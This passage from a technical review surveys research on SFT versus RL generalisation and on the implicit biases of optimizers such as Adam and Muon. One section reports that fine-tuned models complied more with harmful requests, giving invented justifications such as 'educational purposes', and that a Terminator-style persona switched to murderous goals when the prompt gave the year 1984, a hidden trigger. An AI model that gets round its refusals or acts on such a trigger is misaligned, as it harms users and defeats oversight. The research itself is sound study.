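Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each with the correct next move. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts renamed them, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

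Both models scored zero under the new names. To find out why, Lin and colleagues prompted the models to answer in numbers but accepted only the old words as valid answers. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. The models could still play Sokoban, but they no longer followed the prompt's instructions on how to answer.

The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let s be the position on the board, d(s) the correct direction, and m the instruction that gives each direction a name. The correct answer is m(d(s)). During training the instruction was always the same one, m₀, so two rules fit every example:

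- **Follow the instruction:** work out the direction, then look up its name in m.
- **Ignore the instruction:** work out the direction, then give its name in m₀.

The two rules have the same training loss, so the data don't favour the first. Lin and colleagues then drew four random words for each training example and stated in the prompt which direction each word meant. If they drew from 1,000 single-token words, a model that didn't use the instruction could give the right word a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, a loss of 6.9 per answer. A model that used the list of four words but not their meanings could reach 1 in 4, a loss of 1.4. Only a model that used the whole instruction could bring the loss close to zero.

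The table shows success rates for Qwen. "With reasoning" means that the training responses include worked reasoning before the move.

| Training | Original names (%) | Letters (%) | Numbers (%) | Random symbols (%) | Fake test (%) | Larger board, two boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Varied names, answers only | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
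| Fixed names, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 | 28 |
| Varied names, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 0 | 10 |

Varied names fixed the failure on renamed moves but did nothing for harder puzzles, where including reasoning in the responses helped more. Penalizing the fine-tuned model for moving away from the original also helped with renamed moves, but less than varied prompts did. That makes sense if the penalty only slows the drift towards the shortcut, while varied prompts make the shortcut fit the training data worse.

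The card-game results support varied prompts less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. Training with several values for the face cards raised Llama's score from 0% to 64% when the face cards all counted as 5. But on the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where they count as 11, 12 and 13, models trained on varied prompts without reasoning scored only 7% (Qwen) and 6% (Llama), while both models scored 86% when trained with reasoning and a fixed rule. The models trained without reasoning scored even lower, 3% and 4%, when a problem contained a number from 14 to 19, so much of their failure probably came from unfamiliar arithmetic rather than from ignoring the rule.

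The RL version of Llama is a weak baseline, because it solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on. The reasoning in the SFT data also came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with RL on each task. The experiments therefore show that SFT can teach a general skill with the right examples, but not that a developer could have obtained those examples without RL.

### Wording, situation, response and task

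In the invented example, the developer's 1,000 conversations about faulty Python functions could be diverse in at least four ways, each of which would make a different narrow rule fit the data less well.

| What varies | Change to the conversations | Narrow rule that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Users ask about the code in hundreds of ways | Confess after "Is this function correct?" |
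| Situation | Some have system prompts, long histories or an angry user | Confess only in short, calm conversations |
| Response | Each admission is worded differently and names the actual bug | Recite one sentence |
| Task | The errors concern history, budgets and train bookings | Confess only about Python |

A model trained on hundreds of phrasings could still learn to confess only about Python. None of these changes would prevent false confessions as long as the assistant is wrong in every training conversation.

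Features that never vary across the training examples can also change a model's internal activations regardless of the prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it produce text similar in format to the fine-tuning data.

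Varying the responses raises the lowest training loss a model can reach. If eight different admissions are equally common after the same prompt, the best possible model gives each a probability of one eighth, so the loss per response can't fall below about 2.1. With a single fixed admission, it can fall almost to zero. Matching two runs by training loss therefore only makes sense if both use the same data.

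### More solutions to the same problems

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied the responses and kept the problems the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT matched RL on mathematics but did worse on the other kinds of reasoning.

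However, RL had received more data than SFT. It had sampled eight attempts at each problem, while SFT had seen one correct solution. Hou and colleagues therefore built larger SFT datasets. When SFT trained on about 39,000 solutions, matching the number of correct solutions RL had produced for each problem, it came close to RL on the other kinds of reasoning. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers brought SFT level with RL or slightly ahead. The researchers suggest that failed attempts can still contain useful steps.

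The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. In the enlarged dataset, the best mixture was 90% and 10%, and SFT on it beat RL. As in Lin and colleagues' work, the SFT data that beat RL came largely from a model that had already been trained with RL.

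Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra solutions to the rare methods they contain. Another model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of these methods. But the researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large will cover more methods even if the mix of methods is the same. Better evidence is that models trained on more data used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

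Answer format may explain some of the original gap. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives roughly 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. A score so far below chance suggests that the scorer could not parse many of the answers, so the model may have lost less reasoning ability than its average score indicates.

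### Varied problems or better responses

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, compared the effects of problem variety and response content. They fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of about 20,000 examples each. One dataset came from Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its problems are all of one kind, but its responses contain long reasoning with false starts, backtracking and checks. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B.

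| Training data | Competition maths (%) | Science (%) | Coding (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Varied maths, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Varied maths, same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Countdown only, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |
| Varied maths, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |

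Training on reasoning about one toy game improved performance in science and coding more than training on polished solutions to varied mathematics problems. So a narrow set of tasks can teach something broad if the responses show a way of working that is useful elsewhere. The reasoning responses were long and contained many more tokens to learn from, which may account for part of the difference. Varied problems helped most when the responses included reasoning.

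The effect depended on the model. Training on Countdown barely improved the mathematics scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the varied mathematics with reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved little or got worse, and kept writing very long answers. It learned the length of the reasoning without gaining the benefit, much as Sadasivan's small models learned phrases of self-criticism without correcting more errors.

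Training time also mattered. After one pass through the mathematics data, Qwen3-14B had improved at mathematics but hardly at other subjects, and had become worse at following instructions. People had taken this pattern as proof that SFT doesn't generalise. Over eight passes, most scores outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above their starting level.

Ren and colleagues also held the number of training steps at 640, with 32 examples per step. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, higher than the 46.8% from one pass through 20,000 examples. A third run made eight passes through all 20,000 and reached 63.3%, but it used 256 examples per step, so it had more computation as well as more variety than the 2,500-example run.

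Like Hou and colleagues, they compared SFT with RL on the same problems. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests after the same number of updates, though the total computation was not equal. By late 2026 the original slogan no longer held as a general statement about the two methods. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still starts from the observation that RL generalizes better in models that handle images, but it too tries to close the gap by changing the data, in this case by filtering the examples used for SFT.

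### The switch from memorising to generalising

Real datasets make it hard to separate variety from quantity, since adding new contexts usually means adding examples. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated them with artificial data and a tiny transformer trained from random weights. Each training sequence consisted of background tokens from one of ten templates, with a "fact" inserted. A fact was a pair of tokens, and the model had to produce the second after seeing the first. The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appeared, from one in ten to nine in ten, while keeping every fact and every template about equally frequent overall. They then tested the model on facts in templates where those facts had never appeared during training.

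Every version eventually recalled the facts perfectly in familiar templates. When each fact had appeared in only one or two templates, recall in new templates usually failed, and more training did not fix this. The exception was a set-up in which the fact always occupied the same two positions, where low variety only slightly delayed learning, presumably because the model could locate the fact by its position.

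After about 3,000 steps, facts that had appeared in an intermediate number of templates did best in new ones. The most varied data did poorly at first but had overtaken the least varied by 16,000 steps. A model trained on too little variety is nearly perfect on familiar combinations and bad on new ones, whereas a model that has had too little training on varied data is bad on both. A developer with a disappointing out-of-domain score can therefore check the in-domain score before deciding whether to collect more varied examples or train for longer. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the poor result from one pass through 20,000 problems looks like too little training, since the mathematics score was also low.

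Behnia and colleagues also point out that a solution which generalises has the lowest possible training loss at every level of variety, but training on narrow data doesn't find it. When they froze both the input and output embeddings at values from a model trained on varied data, the rest of the network could learn to recall facts in new templates from narrow data alone. This suggests that changing the optimizer could affect the result most when the data are narrow, because both the general solution and the narrow one minimise the loss on narrow data, but only the general one does so on varied data.

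#### How many tasks it takes

The number of tasks can have a similar effect. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of D tasks. In the simplest version, each task is an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls. The model sees a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next draw.

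One possible strategy is to memorise the training urns and work out which one the draws come from. The other is to generalise by estimating the mixture from the draws, which also works for new urns. Suppose there are eight colours and 5 of the first 12 balls are red. The generalising strategy adds one to each colour's count and predicts red with probability (5 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 30%. Suppose also that training used only two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 10%, and the other colours in equal shares. The draws are about 51 times as likely to come from the first urn, so the memorising strategy predicts red with a probability of about 49%. This prediction is excellent if the urn is one of those two but poor if it is new.

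With few urns, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy. Above a certain number they switched to the generalising one, and the change was abrupt. At intermediate numbers, the model generalised first and went over to memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance with one equation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

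N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks, and the last term is how much more complex that strategy is. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the equation to the models' predictions.

In an invented example, α is 0.5 (so N enters as its square root), γΔL is 0.1, and the complexity term is 20. After 10,000 steps the right-hand side is 10 − 20 = −10, which strongly favours generalising. After 90,000 steps it is 30 − 20 = +10, which favours memorising. The switch comes at 40,000 steps. Adding urns raises the complexity term, because more urns take more room to store, and lowers γΔL, because knowing exactly which urns there are gives less advantage. If the complexity term doubles to 40 and γΔL halves to 0.05, the switch comes only at 640,000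 steps, so in practice the model might generalise throughout training.

The equation has only three fitted constants, but it closely reproduced the transformers' predictions. Its average R² was 0.97 on a regression version of the task. Wider networks memorised more, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller for them. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks on which only two strategies matter, and they tested the equation's predictions on sequences from the training tasks.

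The equation also suggests why nobody can infer a threshold for fine-tuning from these experiments. A small transformer with random weights has to learn both strategies from scratch, and the narrow one grows more complex with every task. Fine-tuning starts from a model in which a broad solution may already exist. In the experiment by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, fine-tuning on 208 bird names produced a 19th-century persona, even though the examples had almost no variety of task or wording. If a general persona is simpler to reach than one limited to birds, the complexity term favours generalising even without varied data.

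### From puzzles to dispositions

The experiments on Sokoban and mathematics measure whether a model can still do a task under new conditions. A disposition is what the model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a model may be able to admit an error about a train booking and still not do it, and a test of ability would not detect this.

Variety also plays a different role in the two cases. In Sokoban, the right answer depends on the instruction, so varied instructions teach the model to use them. In the invented example, the developer wants the model to admit its errors however the user asks, and varied wording helps by leaving the model no fixed phrase to react to. But whether the assistant made an error works like the instruction in Sokoban, because it determines whether the assistant should confess. A model trained only on errors can ignore whether it made one, just as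 the Sokoban models ignored the names of the moves.

This may explain why some training on nearly fixed wording generalises well. The 770 short exchanges in Li, Phuong and Tan's dataset hardly varied the wording of the admission, but their matched true and false answers forced the model to distinguish between the two. If so, the dataset varied in the one respect that mattered, and repetition elsewhere did not prevent generalisation. No experiment described here has tested this directly by adding or removing the matched pairs while keeping everything else the same.

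The results of Ren and colleagues come closest to showing a general disposition. Backtracking and checking are work habits that carried over from a number game to science questions. They also appeared in tasks with checkable answers and in long written reasoning, where a useful habit quickly improves accuracy. Admitting an error to an annoyed customer doesn't reduce the training loss in the same way unless the training data include that situation. The puzzle experiments therefore most strongly support varying the wording, because ignoring part of a prompt is the same failure in both settings. They are suggestive at most about varying the task.

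### When variety spreads the wrong behaviour

Varied data make it harder for the model to tie a behaviour to any one context, and this applies to every trait the responses share. If the developer's admissions are all grovelling in tone, spreading them over history, budgets and train bookings will teach the model to grovel everywhere. Similarly, in Riché and Warncke's experiments, rephrasing the inoculation prompts often brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

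In a more serious case, Ren and colleagues found that their models complied with harmful requests much more often after training on mathematics with long reasoning. Training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning had a much smaller effect, so the mathematics alone does not explain the increase. The models' responses to harmful requests also contained more justifications for answering, such as that a request was "for educational purposes". These justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that they came to treat refusal as another obstacle. If so, the same general habit improved the science scores and made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. This remains a hypothesis,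 and longer reasoning also gives a model more room to produce reasons for not refusing.

Inspecting the examples for harmful content would not have caught this, because they were correct mathematics. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports a search that produced 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours. Many of them work across model families and sizes. The search looked specifically for surprising data, so the number doesn't measure how often a developer would create such a dataset by accident. Current frontier models predicted the side effects better than people did, so a developer could have a model review a dataset before training on it.

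Graham and colleagues used training data closer to what real users might choose. Besides dry answers about economics, they trained models on slanted answers about finance, human resources and the sale of food supplements, and on musical preferences such as a liking for country music. This training also shifted the models' political views on other subjects. The team found similarly broad effects along a different axis, from science to pseudoscience. In these experiments, what the examples have in common seems to matter more than how many topics they cover.

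Adding good examples doesn't necessarily determine how a model behaves in situations they don't cover, either. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes a model that was trained to act like a benevolent version of the Terminator, the film character, but took on the murderous original's goals when the prompt gave the year as 1984. None of the training examples showed that behaviour, so filtering out suspicious ones would not have prevented it. The model had combined the examples with what it had already learned about the films. More varied benevolent examples might have helped only if some of them had given the year as 1984.

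The choice of test questions also affects the measured spread. Li and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts closer to the training data, so a varied dataset could look more harmful than a uniform one only because it is closer to more of the test questions. Judges can exaggerate the spread too. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* began as a test of whether ordinary data, or syntax alone, could cause emergent misalignment. In the first results, the evaluation had classified many answers as misaligned that did not seem to be. A comparison between varied and uniform data therefore needs test questions that are roughly the same distance from both datasets, and someone has to read a sample of the answers.

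## What mathematics says about the solutions optimizers reach

An optimizer's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the training data equally well. Mathematicians can calculate this bias exactly, but only for models much simpler than a transformer.

### Three update rules

Let W_t be one weight matrix after t steps, G_t the gradient of the loss for that matrix on a small batch of examples, and η the learning rate. SGD subtracts the gradient:

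$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t$$

A weight whose gradient is ten times larger therefore moves ten times as far. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient:

$$M_t = \beta_1 M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)G_t,\qquad S_t = \beta_2 S_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)G_t^2,\qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat S_t}+\epsilon}$$

M_t is a running average of the gradient, and S_t is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly these averages change. The square, root and division apply to each entry separately. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, the fraction is very close to +1 or −1 for every weight with a non-zero gradient, so these weights all move by about η. AdamW also multiplies W_t by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is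 the weight decay.

Muon works on the whole matrix instead of its separate entries. Any matrix M is a sum of simple pieces, its singular value decomposition:

$$M_t = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,\qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, UV^\top$$

Here M_t is again a running average of the gradient. Each column v_k of V is an input direction, each column u_k of U is an output direction, and the singular value σ_k in Σ measures how strongly the matrix connects the two. Muon replaces every non-zero σ_k with 1, so a direction that barely appears in the gradient gets as large a step as the dominant one.

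Muon only approximates this, because an exact decomposition is slow. It scales the matrix to size 1 and applies a fixed polynomial to it five times. Singular values of 1 and 0.1 come out at about 0.70 and 0.71, but 0.0001 comes out at about 0.05, so the weakest directions stay weak.

### Steepest descent under different norms

Each of the three rules chooses the step D, of limited size, that lowers the loss fastest. To a first approximation, D changes the loss by ⟨G, D⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of D and the gradient G. The best step depends on the norm used to measure size. *Mousse* (2026) compares the three optimizers this way, and the table applies the comparison to an invented gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1.

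| Norm that limits the step | Optimizer | Rows of the step, apart from its sign and scale | Singular values of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius: root of the sum of squared entries | SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 |
| Max-norm: largest absolute entry | Sign descent, a simplified Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| Spectral: largest singular value | Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 |

SGD keeps the imbalance between the two directions and Muon removes it. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, makes the entries equal and in this case loses the weaker direction altogether.

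The Muon row follows from an argument that *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits to Bernstein and Newhouse. The change in loss, written in terms of the pieces of G, is the sum of σ_k(u_kᵀDv_k). If no singular value of D exceeds 1, each u_kᵀDv_k is at least −1, so the loss can fall by at most the sum of G's singular values. The step D = −UVᵀ achieves this maximum decrease. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) derives the sign rule from the max-norm in the same way.

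Soligo and colleagues found the broadly misaligned solution more efficient under the Frobenius norm, so their result may not hold in the norms that suit Adam and Muon. But steepest descent describes a single step, and over many steps every optimizer could in principle still reach the same solution.

### One equation with many solutions

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that Adam and Muon can reach different solutions even in a very simple problem. A linear model has one training example, an input x with target y, and the loss is half the squared error of Wx. If x has more than one entry, infinitely many matrices W fit the example exactly. Training starts from W = 0, with step sizes that shrink towards zero but have an infinite sum. The proof uses sign descent in place of Adam, and a version of Muon with exact orthogonalization and no running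 average.

- Sign descent converges to W = y sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, where sign(x) keeps only the sign of each entry and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. Of all exact solutions, this one has the smallest max-norm.
- Muon converges to W = yxᵀ/‖x‖₂², where ‖x‖₂² is the sum of the squared entries. This one has the smallest spectral norm.

On the training example x = (3, 1), y = 1, sign descent reaches the weights (1, 1)/4 = (0.25, 0.25), and Muon reaches (3, 1)/10 = (0.3, 0.1). Both give the correct output, since 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. But on the new input (3, −1), the sign-descent model outputs 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and the Muon model outputs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

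The proof depends on the direction of each optimizer's steps. The gradient is the current error times x, so its two entries are always in the ratio 3 to 1. Sign descent discards that ratio and moves both weights equally. Muon equalises the gradient's non-zero singular values, but a gradient from one example has only one, so Muon rescales the gradient and keeps its direction. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction and therefore reaches the same solution as Muon here. This agrees with the general result, cited in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), that gradient descent in such linear models finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

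Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights W₀, but Qu and colleagues show that in this model the starting point only changes the target. The optimizer learns a correction that fits the remaining error, y − W₀x, and the same formulas apply to that correction. Suppose W₀ = (0.2, 0), which already gives 0.6 on (3, 1). The corrections are then (0.1, 0.1) for sign descent and (0.12, 0.04) for Muon, and the answers on (3, −1) are 0.8 and 0.92. The gap between the answers shrinks from 0.3 to 0.12, in proportion to the error left to correct. If the same holds in larger models, the optimizer matters least for behaviour that the pretrained model already almost shows.

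LoRA may narrow the gap further. In a simplified version that fixes the matrix A and trains only B, sign descent and Muon reach the same solution at rank 1 but can differ at higher ranks. Ordinary LoRA trains both matrices, though, and could represent either solution even at rank 1.

### Classification and the largest margin

Language models choose among tokens, so their loss behaves more like a classifier's than like a squared error. When a linear classifier can separate its training data, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the direction in which they grow matters most. Gradient descent tends toward the direction with the largest margin (the smallest score in favour of a correct label across the training examples) for a given Frobenius norm. Exact Muon does the same for the spectral norm.

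*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example in which gradient descent and Muon lead to different classifiers. The only training input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and its score is found by multiplying each entry by the matching weight and adding the products. When scaled to give this input a score of 1, the diagonal weights are 0.4 and 0.2 in gradient descent's direction and 1/3 each in Muon's. On a new input with 2 and −3 on the diagonal, gradient descent's score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and Muon's is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, so the two classifiers choose opposite labels.

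Their main theorem reverses this conclusion for Muon as people run it in practice. Before applying the polynomial, the software divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷. Once the gradient is much smaller than that constant, the division no longer normalises it, and the polynomial acts on such small values almost like multiplication by a fixed number. Muon then behaves like gradient descent and ends in the same direction.

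The theorem is more useful as a warning about idealised proofs than as a description of fine-tuning. For inputs of size 1 and the default settings, it assumes a learning rate of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a lower one with a running average, but Qu and colleagues fine-tuned with Muon at rates of 10⁻⁵ or more. Practical runs also stop long before the gradient falls below 10⁻⁷.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends margin results to some nonlinear networks and covers the common setup in which Muon trains the weight matrices and Adam trains the remaining weights. It proves only that the limit of training satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. In a nonlinear network, a solution with a smaller margin can also satisfy those conditions.

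### Strong components first, or all at the same speed

The results so far concern where training ends. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps may stop well before that point, so the order in which a model learns things could matter more. The standard setting for studying this order is a two-layer linear network, which multiplies the input by one matrix and then another. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) brings together earlier results by Saxe and colleagues on gradient descent and by Vasudeva and colleagues on a simplified version of Muon that is exact and has no running average.

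A singular value decomposition splits the correlation between inputs and targets into components. Each links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the targets, and its singular value s is its strength. Let σ(t) be how much of a component the network has learned by time t. From a very small start,

$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma),\qquad \text{simplified Muon: } \sigma(t) = \min(t^2,\, s)$$

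Under gradient descent, a component of strength s at first grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights as well as to s. Strong components become much larger than weak ones early in training, and the loss falls in stages with plateaus between them. Under simplified Muon, all components grow at the same rate, and the weak ones finish first because their final values are smaller.

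Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001. By the time gradient descent has learned 90% of the strong component, it has learned about 1% of the weak one. Simplified Muon finishes learning the weak component long before that point. Gradient descent therefore passes through solutions with few components before reaching the full solution, a form of simplicity bias that simplified Muon lacks.

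Both optimizers still end with the same function, because the targets require all the components and the components do not compete. The order in which the components are learned affects behaviour only if training stops early or if learning one component leaves less of the target for another to fit.

Dragutinović and colleagues describe such a competition, building on work by Saxe and colleagues. A network must connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output, through either one shared route or a separate route for each pair. Under gradient descent, the shared route receives gradient from every pair that uses it, so it grows faster and wins. Simplified Muon equalises the steps and removes this advantage, so which route wins depends on other conditions, such as the random starting weights. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the two equations above. If it carried over to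 fine-tuning, gradient descent would favour a single tendency to admit errors over separate tendencies to admit them in code, history and budgets, provided the training data covered all three.

They also prove a version for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In a simplified linear form of attention, gradient descent trains one head at a time, while simplified Muon trains all of them together. Their proof assumes that the weights start small and already aligned with the patterns in the data.

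Adam is harder to analyse because scaling each weight separately can mix the components. But in a network whose matrices are all diagonal, sign descent follows the same path as simplified Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that Adam also loses the simplicity bias. Replacing AdamW with Muon may therefore change the order of learning much less than replacing either with SGD.

### Noise from small batches

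The speeds are equal only when the optimizer uses the exact gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) prove in *From Parallel to Sequential* that small-batch noise restores an order of learning under simplified Muon.

Without noise, two components with true gradients of 0.1 and 0.01 both produce a step of size 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, the measured sign is often wrong, and the average step in the right direction is only 0.080 for the first component and 0.008 for the second, the same 10 to 1 ratio as the gradients. Noise therefore restores the information about size that Muon discards, and larger components grow faster again.

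For large noise, the growth equation for a component of strength s becomes, after a rescaling of time,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \sqrt{\sigma}\,(s-\sigma)$$

In the example with strengths 4 and 1, simplified Muon has now learned about 54% of the weak component when it has learned 90% of the strong one. It again learns the strong component first, but the gap is far smaller than under gradient descent, which has learned 1% of the weak component at that point. Adding layers widens the gap, and with very many layers the equation approaches the one for gradient descent in a two-layer network.

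The proof assumes Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, with a variance proportional to the loss. Jacobs and Burkholz extend it to noise in which extreme values are much more common, but they acknowledge that real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions. The theorem describes the average path, and a single run with a large learning rate may stray from it.

Even with noise, sign descent can reach a different final solution from gradient descent. In a two-layer network with diagonal matrices, each effective weight is the product of two trained numbers. When those numbers start near zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute effective weights, while noisy sign descent finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute effective weights each raised to the power 1.5. The table applies both rules to the earlier example, in which three times the first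 weight plus the second must equal 1.

| Model | Optimizer | Weights | Answer on (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Sign descent | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| One layer | Muon or gradient descent | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.8 |
| Two diagonal layers | Noisy sign descent | (0.32, 0.04) | 0.93 |
| Two diagonal layers | Gradient descent | (0.33, 0) | 1 |

All four models output 1 on the training input. Adding a layer changes the output of the model trained with gradient descent by 0.2 on the new input, so a complete statement about an optimizer's bias must specify the architecture. It must also specify the batch size, because the result for noisy sign descent depends on the noise.

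### A problem in which equal learning helps

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that seems to favour Muon. The theorem concerns a linear classifier for many classes arranged in groups, such as breeds of dog within the group "dog". Each input has a part of strength a that its whole group shares and a part of strength b that is unique to its class, with b at least as large as a. The theorem compares the optimizers when each first reaches a given training loss, as a fair comparison requires.

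The result depends on a ratio ρ, which says how much more strongly the classifier separates groups than it separates classes within a group. With n classes in each group,

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{\sqrt{a^2n+b^2}}{b},\qquad \rho_{\text{sign descent}} = 1+\frac{an}{b}$$

If a = b and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for sign descent, which again stands in for Adam. Gradient descent's ratio changes during training but stays above Muon's until the loss is extremely small. The class most easily confused with the correct one is usually in the same group, so a classifier that mostly separates groups has a small margin. Muon therefore has the largest average margin at equal loss. Its outputs also have the highest effective rank, meaning they use the available directions most evenly, and this is what the paper means by "richer" features. The proof applies in the limit of many groups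 and many classes per group.

The theorem is compatible with the results on simplicity bias, because in both cases Muon gives weak components a larger share than gradient descent does. This helps in Ruan and colleagues' problem because telling two breeds apart requires the weaker component. In that problem, every class also appears in training and no component is misleading. The margin measures how clearly the classifier separates classes seen in training, so it cannot show whether the model would treat an unfamiliar situation correctly.

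Sign descent behaves differently here than in the equation with x = (3, 1), where it gave the weak feature more weight than Muon did. It equalises the entries of the matrix rather than its directions. Each feature in the equation had its own weight, but in the group problem many equal entries add up to one dominant direction, as in the step whose rows were (1, 1) and (1, 1). Whether Adam favours strong or weak features may therefore depend on how those features are spread over a model's weights.

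### Disposition as the strong or the weak component

These theorems don't refer to dispositions or phrasing, so to apply them, suppose one input feature records that the assistant has made an error and another records that the user has asked "Is this function correct?" The output is the tendency to admit an error. In the linear model with one training example, the feature with the value 3 is strong and the one with the value 1 is weak. When a user words the question differently, the phrasing feature is zero. The table gives the model's output in that case, and an output of 1 would mean complete transfer.

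| Optimizer | Error feature strong, phrasing weak | Error feature weak, phrasing strong |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or Muon | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Gradient descent teaches the more general behaviour in one column and the less general behaviour in the other, with the same mathematics.

The disposition would be the strong component only if the feature behind it were large in the model's internal activity and present throughout the training data, while features of the wording were small or varied from one example to the next. Pretraining could make the disposition's feature large, as it may have done for the persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

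Varied wording can also reduce the weight a model gives to phrasing. Suppose the error feature and the phrasing features all have size 1, and the 1,000 conversations use 100 phrasings equally often. Each phrasing feature appears in 1% of the examples and the error feature in all of them. In a one-layer linear model, gradient descent gives the error feature a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.5 when there is only one phrasing. Sign descent on the full dataset still gives it 0.5, because it moves every weight equally however rarely the feature appears. With batches of one example, sign descent also reaches about 0.99, because each phrasing's weight then moves only when that phrasing occurs. So the benefit of varied data may depend on the optimizer and the batch size.

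The reverse is just as plausible for narrow data. If every conversation contains the same question, its phrasing is as consistent as the error, and a model can detect that phrasing directly from the tokens. Detecting a real bug takes more computation and may produce only a weak signal in the model's activations. Sadasivan's small models fit this pattern, since they learned phrases of self-criticism without learning to correct errors.

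Even an optimizer that prefers simple solutions may learn the wording of the examples instead of a general disposition. In the linear theorems, a simple solution is one with few components. "Always reply with this sentence" is about as simple as a rule can be, and simpler than a disposition that depends on whether the assistant was wrong. Simplicity bias would then favour the memorised sentence, at least until training includes cases in which the assistant was right.

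### Gaps between the theorems and fine-tuning

Several differences stand between these models and a pretrained transformer.

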